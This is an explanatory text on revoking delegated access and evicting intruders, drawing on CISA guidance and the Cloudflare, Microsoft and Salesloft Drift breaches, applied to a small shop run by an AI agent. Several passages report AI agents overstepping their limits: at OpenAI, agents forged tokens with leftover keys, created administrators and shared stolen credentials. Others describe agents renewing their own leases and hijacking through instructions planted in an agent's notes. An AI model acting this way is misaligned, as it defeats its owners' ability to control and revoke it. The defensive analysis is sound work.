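An owner can revoke an account, machine or key only if they know it exists. Under a lease, each of these stops working at a set time unless somebody renews it, so forgotten ones expire too. *A temporal access control mechanism for database systems* (Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, 1996) describes database permissions that expire automatically after a set period. Cloudflare's temporary accounts also expire unless a human claims them, which only has to happen once.

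If an agent can renew its own leases, it will keep everything running even after it has gone wrong. The owner could instead have a separate program renew the leases only while the task that created them is open. When she closes the task, everything lapses by the end of its current lease, including machines she never knew about. If each agent renews its own subagents' leases and a lease can outlast the one above it, the delays can add up to kT, as they do with tokens.

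Short leases end access sooner but need more renewals. A tree of 156 agents with five-minute leases needs 1,872 renewals an hour, and one failed renewal can stop work that should have continued. The owner might choose four hours for a test machine and a month for the live shop, with a warning a week before the month-long lease ends. When the database's lease ends, the provider should switch off the database but keep its data, since losing the shop's orders would be worse than paying for a forgotten machine.

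Leases also depend on the issuer. The owner can put a lease on a cloud machine through her own account, but she can't put one on a hosting account if the hosting company doesn't offer leases.

### Interrupted work and central services

Revocation can leave a job half done. System R avoided this by checking a user's rights to a table once per transaction, so a revocation took effect only after the transaction ended. That works when a transaction takes seconds, but an agent may work for hours, and the owner may be revoking its access because of what it is doing. If the database builder loses access while it is moving orders to a new table, some customers' orders may be in both tables and others in neither. If the owner only wants to reassign the work, she can avoid most of these errors by letting it finish the current batch. If she thinks somebody has hijacked it, she should stop it immediately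 and repair the tables herself.

An agent that loses its access also can't clean up. If the owner deletes the agent's cloud role before the agent shuts down the machines it started, it can no longer do so. Zhou and Zhang point out that a subagent may keep working after its parent has changed the plan, and that an agent may repeat an operation because it never learned whether the first attempt worked. Someone therefore has to check what was still in progress when the access was withdrawn.

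Fast revocation usually requires a central service as well. One that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. During an outage, the services that check with it can refuse every request, which stops all the agents, or accept requests unchecked, which lets revoked agents back in. They could also rely on answers up to five minutes old, which would cover short outages but could delay every revocation by up to five minutes. Whoever runs a server like Sweeney's also holds every user's credentials in one place, which makes the server an attractive target.

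### Revoking everything in the pottery shop

Suppose the pottery owner now wants to withdraw everything that came from her original grant:

| What she wants to end | What she has to do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access of the agent and the database builder | Deny the role's existing sessions and delete the role | Everything they created |
| Storage key | Delete it at the cloud provider | Copies of files that somebody downloaded with it |
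| Machine | Stop it at the cloud provider | Credentials copied from it, until they expire |
| Publishing key | Cancel it at the hosting company | Changes to the live site |
| Hosting account | Close it at the hosting company | The bill up to that day |
| Page designer and tester | Stop them in the agent software | Any account the tester opened |

She can withdraw the first three at the cloud provider, although each needs a separate command. No single company controls all of the cloud, the hosting account and the agent software on her laptop, so nobody can revoke everything with one command.

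Shared signals could give her one if both companies accepted them and the agent had opened the hosting account through her identity provider. But the agent signed up with an e-mail address and a password, so the hosting company cannot tell that a message about her cloud role concerns this account. VERA has the same difficulty because the hosting company never signed a record of the delegation.

Nobody can take back the customers' addresses if the machine sent them somewhere else. The owner can ask whoever received them to delete their copies, but she can't check that they did.

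## Removing an intruder who may have left accounts and keys behind

The pottery owner could list what to withdraw because she knew what her agent had created. If a stranger hijacks the agent or copies its cloud credential, she no longer knows everything that was created. She can still revoke the grants she knows about and whatever came from them, but eradication means removing all the access an intruder may hold, including grants nobody has found yet.

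The owner's delegation graph may be missing some of that access, or may show it as legitimate, because an intruder can add a user whose name looks like an employee's. The system that issues credentials may also be compromised. If the intruder has its signing key, he can make a new token even after the owner cancels every token on her list, as agents at OpenAI did in July 2026 with key material left over from an earlier break-in.

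### CISA's eviction procedure

In December 2020, US agencies began responding to intruders who had added malicious code to SolarWinds Orion, a program for monitoring networks. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides the response into preparation, eviction and follow-up.

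Preparation starts with finding out how far the intruder got. Responders treat every credential seen on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system later accessed with those credentials as compromised. They trace the intrusion forwards from the break-in, unlike BackTracker, which works backwards to find the cause. If an agency can't confirm that all activity under its credentials was harmless, CISA tells it to assume that the intruder has the most powerful credentials on the affected server.

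Responders also have to keep their plans off any compromised system. An intruder who reads the staff's e-mail could learn which account they plan to close first, and could then open another.

The eviction itself has eleven steps. The main ones, in CISA's order, are:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Replace the key that signs logins, twice.
3. Remove known malicious software.
4. Remove any login device, such as a phone that generates codes, that nobody can account for.
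5. Rebuild altered machines.
6. Regain control of the administrator accounts.
7. Change all passwords and other secrets.
8. Cut the link between the office network and the cloud, clean up the cloud's administrators and applications, and revoke all existing tokens.
9. Restart every machine and check that each step is complete.

CISA gives few reasons for this order, but most are easy to work out. If an employee types a new password into an infected machine, the intruder gets it, so responders have to rebuild the machines before changing passwords. They revoke cloud tokens only after securing the cloud administrator accounts, because an intruder who still controlled one could sign in again or let somebody else in.

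As long as the intruder has one credential that can create others, responders who remove credentials one at a time may never finish. They can't remove them all at the same instant, but if they disconnect the intruder first, it matters much less that the work takes days.

CISA expects an agency's network to be offline for three to five days during the removal. The agency may disconnect only part of the network if it can identify every compromised machine, identity and system. That is difficult because, as CISA warns, an intruder with stolen credentials will often look like an ordinary user.

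### Replacing a stolen signing key

On many office networks, Microsoft's Active Directory keeps the list of users and issues the tickets that let them into other machines. It protects those tickets with a key derived from the password of an account called krbtgt. An intruder who has this key can forge a ticket for any user.

One reset isn't enough, because Active Directory remembers the previous password as well as the current one so that tickets already in use keep working:

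| | Current key | Previous key | Does the stolen key still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resets | Stolen key | An older key | Yes |
| After the first reset | New key 1 | Stolen key | Yes |
| After the second reset | New key 2 | New key 1 | No |

The second reset has to wait until the first has reached every server, which can take a long time on a large network. In the meantime the stolen key remains usable, which is another reason to disconnect first.

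Other issuers need the same care. If a cloud service starts signing tokens with a new key but still accepts the old one, an intruder who has the old key can still sign valid tokens. Restoring the issuer from a backup can also bring the old key back into use. Once services reject the old key, honest users' tokens fail too, and everyone has to sign in again.

Responders also still have to find any accounts that the intruder created with the old key.

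### When rebuilding is safer than cleaning

Let X be everything that gives the intruder access, F the part of it that responders have found, and K everything they decide to keep in a rebuilt system. Cleaning removes F and leaves

X \ F

Rebuilding removes everything outside K and leaves

X ∩ K

Responders who clean a system must therefore recognise everything bad in it. Recognising what is good, which rebuilding requires, is usually easier. The pottery owner may not know how many users an intruder added to her cloud account, but she knows that her shop needs its photographs, its orders and a handful of programs.

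CISA advises responders to wipe a machine and reinstall its software if a known malicious actor altered it. Wiping it may be unnecessary if the intruder only read data on it. If the intruder had administrator credentials or abused the system that authenticates users to the cloud, CISA advises organisations to treat every identity that depends on the same systems as compromised. It says a full rebuild is in many cases the safest action against an intruder as capable as this one.

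A rebuild fails if K contains something bad, such as a backup made after the break-in or a program with the intruder's key written into it. It also does nothing about secrets the intruder copied that still work elsewhere. Responders have to fix whatever let the intruder in, and even then the intruder may find another way, as agents did after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory.

### The credentials that Cloudflare missed

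On 18 October 2023, an intruder got into Cloudflare's systems with a token taken from Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. Cloudflare wrote that month that its responders had quickly identified the "complete scope of compromise". They set out to replace all the leaked credentials, which numbered in the thousands.

*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, explains that Cloudflare's staff missed four credentials because they wrongly believed they were unused. One was a token that gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which held its internal wiki and bug reports. The other three were service accounts, one of which had administrator rights over the bug reports.

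The intruder began probing on 14 November and got into the Atlassian software the next day. They opened 36 of more than two million bug reports. Some were about replacing secrets, and others were about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in. CISA tells responders to keep records of a response out of an intruder's reach.

On 16 November, the intruder used the administrator's service account to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's. The new account would still work if Cloudflare closed the service account. On 22 November, the intruder installed Sliver, a program for controlling a machine remotely. The intruder downloaded 76 code repositories to the Atlassian server, and Cloudflare assumed that copies had left the company.

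Cloudflare removed these in turn after an automatic alert on 23 November:

| Time (UTC) | Event | What the intruder still had |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Nov, 15:58 | The intruder adds the service account to an administrators' group | Everything |
| 16:00 | Automatic alert | Everything |
| 16:35 | Cloudflare deactivates the service account | The new user and Sliver |
| 17:23 | Cloudflare finds and deactivates the new user | Sliver |
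| 21:31 | Cloudflare blocks the intruder's known internet addresses | Sliver |
| 24 Nov, 10:44 | Last known activity | Sliver |
| 11:59 | Cloudflare removes Sliver | Nothing that investigators could find |

The intruder was last active more than 17 hours after Cloudflare had closed both accounts. Cloudflare responded quickly by most standards, but the intruder had prepared for losing any one account.

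Afterwards, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and wiped and restarted every machine in its global network. It also returned equipment from a data centre in Brazil to the manufacturers. They found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway. The main effort lasted until 5 January. CrowdStrike, a security company that Cloudflare hired, found no activity that Cloudflare's own investigators had missed.

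This was a lot of work for an intrusion that never reached customers' data, but Cloudflare had once before thought it knew the full extent of a break-in, and it could not easily tell beforehand which of the 5,000 credentials mattered.

### The chance of missing none

Suppose responders have to replace n credentials and miss each one with probability p. If the misses are independent, the chance that they miss none is

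(1 − p)ⁿ

With 5,000 credentials and one miss in a thousand, this is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. On average they would miss five.

| Credentials | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 60.7% | 95.1% |

For a 90% chance of getting all 5,000, the responders could afford to miss only about one in 47,000.

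The formula assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful. Cloudflare missed its four credentials for the same reason, and misses that share a cause tend to occur together. For a given p, this concentrates the misses in fewer clean-ups, so a clean-up that misses nothing is more likely than the formula gives. At the extreme, if responders miss either every credential or none, the chance of missing none is 99.9%, however many credentials there are.

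A second check also helps less if it misses credentials for the same reasons as the first. If an independent check caught 99% of the misses, p would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and the chance of missing none of the 5,000 credentials would rise from 0.7% to 95%. But a second team that also skipped credentials marked as unused would have missed the same four.

Reducing n is easier. Replacing a signing key can invalidate thousands of tokens at once, and an owner who deletes an entire cloud project doesn't have to find each key in it. The formula covers only credentials on the responders' list, so it leaves out any account the intruder added that nobody has noticed.

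### Accounts and applications added at Microsoft

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected intruders in its corporate e-mail. It calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the American and British governments identify it as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft (2024), the group broke in in late November 2023 by trying common passwords on accounts until one worked. That account belonged to an old test environment and didn't require a second proof of identity.

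In its guidance for responders, Microsoft (2024) describes how the group got from there to executives' mailboxes:

1. It used the test account to find and take over an old test application that had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems.
2. It created more applications.
3. It created a user in the corporate systems and used it to approve access for those applications.
4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that can open any mailbox.

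Closing the first account wouldn't have undone the later steps. Applications sign in with their own credentials, so even resetting every employee's password would have left the applications with access to e-mail. Microsoft warns that intruders create applications partly to keep access after losing the account they started with.

Defenders therefore have to review applications and the approvals behind them as well as people's accounts. Microsoft recommends listing every identity's privileges and looking hardest at identities that nobody recognises or uses any more. An application that starts reading much more mail soon after somebody adds a credential to it also deserves attention. Blocking IP addresses helped little in this case because the group sent its traffic through a constantly changing set of home internet connections.

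Removing the group from the mailboxes didn't stop the attack either. In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached its source code. By March, Microsoft (2024) had found that the group was using information from the stolen e-mails to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had reached some source code and internal systems. The e-mails included secrets that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. In February, the group also tried common passwords up to ten times as often as in January, when the volume was already high.

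Microsoft contacted customers as it found their secrets. It could disable its own accounts, but customers had to change their own passwords.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent for company websites, sold by Salesloft. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for all of them.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder was active at the company from 22 March 2025. The intruder got into Salesloft's account at the code-hosting site GitHub, downloaded code and added a guest user, then entered Drift's cloud environment at AWS and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to copy data from Salesforce and search it for more secrets, such as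 AWS keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, but this didn't cover every service the thief could reach. Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's e-mail integration and had used them on 9 August. They then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

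The clean-up also depended on how each customer had connected Drift. For OAuth connections, Salesloft replaced the client keys that it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected tokens. For connections that used API keys, each customer had to revoke the key in the other service.

Cloudflare, also a customer, heard about the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. Its investigation found that on 17 August the thief had copied the text of support requests from Cloudflare's customers in just over three minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into those requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in them and replaced every one, though it saw no sign of misuse. It also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, then reconnected them one at a time with new secrets.

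Each affected organisation had to do this work itself. If 700 organisations each had a 99% chance of removing everything, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all succeeded would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%.

A related attack followed in November through Gainsight, another company whose applications connect to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reports that more than 200 Salesforce customers may have lost data. Gainsight had earlier confirmed that it was a victim of the Drift theft, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025). The attackers say they used secrets from that theft to get into Gainsight. That would fit what Larsen and colleagues saw the thief looking for, but it is the attackers' own account.

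### How long intruders and leaked secrets last

The three cases give some idea of how long an intruder can remain and how long a leaked secret can keep working:

| What lasted | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's missed service account | Leak, 18 October 2023 | Deactivated, 23 November | 36 days |
| Intruder at Cloudflare | First probe, 14 November 2023 | Last known activity, 24 November | 10 days |
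| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, before detection | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | About 6 or 7 weeks |
| Intrusion at Salesloft | 22 March 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 167 days |
| Drift's Salesforce tokens | First known misuse, 8 August 2025 | Revoked, 20 August | 12 days |

These cases are well known, so they can't show what is typical, and they leave out intruders nobody has found. But they lasted a long time compared with most agent tasks, and they suggest how long to keep watching. CISA asks agencies to monitor closely for weeks after they reconnect, because the SolarWinds intruders had shown "extreme patience". It also sets aside 60 days for tightening control of administrator accounts.

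The intruder at Cloudflare waited 27 days before trying the leaked credentials. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of services connected to Salesforce every week. Weekly replacement in 2023 would have disabled the four credentials before the intruder tried them, but only if it had included them. A program that replaces secrets from a list can miss the same ones a person would. An expiry date set by the issuer would avoid this, because a secret would stop working even if it was missing from the list.

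### When the intruder is a set of agents

Agents can leave defenders much less time. Cloudflare took 83 minutes after the alert to find the user the intruder had added. An agent creating one key a minute would have created 83 in that time. OpenAI's agents weren't that fast, but they created two administrators within 25 minutes.

Agents can also share stolen credentials or leave them for later agents to find, as OpenAI's agents did, so stopping the agents that broke in is not enough.

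Defenders have one advantage if the agents are their own, because they can stop the agents' software and read its logs. Microsoft could not stop Midnight Blizzard this way. But defenders also have to clean up the agent itself. If a stranger's instruction is still in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions, the next session may read it and start the intrusion again, with new credentials that the owner has just supplied.

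Ordinary use of agents also makes intruders harder to notice. Microsoft's advice to look for identities that nobody recognises works well in a company that adds a few applications a month. If agents create hundreds of identities a day, nobody will recognise most of them. The defender then needs a record of which task each identity belongs to, so that software can find the ones with no task.

Software can already do several parts of the defence quickly. Cloudflare's alert came two minutes after the change that triggered it. Larsen and colleagues recommend TruffleHog, a free program that searches text for secrets, which the Drift thief also used. A defender who runs such a search before a break-in can remove the secrets an intruder would otherwise find.

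Software can also help to plan an eviction. According to MeriTalk, CISA's Jermaine Roebuck said that organisations had struggled to choose the right steps and put them in the right order. In July 2025, CISA released a free tool to help with this (*Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025). Responders describe what the intruder did, and the tool matches it with suitable actions from a database called COUN7ER. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Eviction Strategies Tool to Aid Incident Response*, the database holds more than 100 actions and the tool produces a plan in minutes. The plan depends on what responders have found, so it won't cover an account that nobody has noticed.

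Automatic suspension would respond faster than either. A program could disable any new administrator that doesn't match an approved task, then ask a person what to do. It will sometimes be wrong, so it should start with actions that are easy to undo, such as suspending an account instead of deleting it. The program also needs considerable authority, so an intruder who took it over, or tricked an AI agent that was running it, could lock out the defenders.

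The pottery owner has no security team, but her shop is small enough to rebuild. If she thinks somebody has hijacked her agent, she could proceed like this:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the laptop it runs on. Make plans by telephone, since the agent may be able to read her e-mail.
2. On a different computer, change the password of the business's mailbox, end its other sessions, and check for forwarding rules she didn't set.
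3. Secure her own administrator login at the cloud provider. Then block the agent's roles, delete unfamiliar users and keys, and stop unfamiliar machines in every region, including those she never uses.
4. Open a new cloud account, copy over the photographs and orders, and install the shop's programs from versions she trusts. Close the old account once she has saved its logs.
5. Change the hosting password, cancel every publishing key and put a clean copy of the site online.
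6. Wipe the laptop and start a new agent without the old one's notes or keys.
7. Check the bills, sign-in alerts and list of users every few days for the next two months.

If she changed the hosting password first, an intruder in her mailbox could reset it. If she did everything on the laptop, they might see each new password as she typed it.
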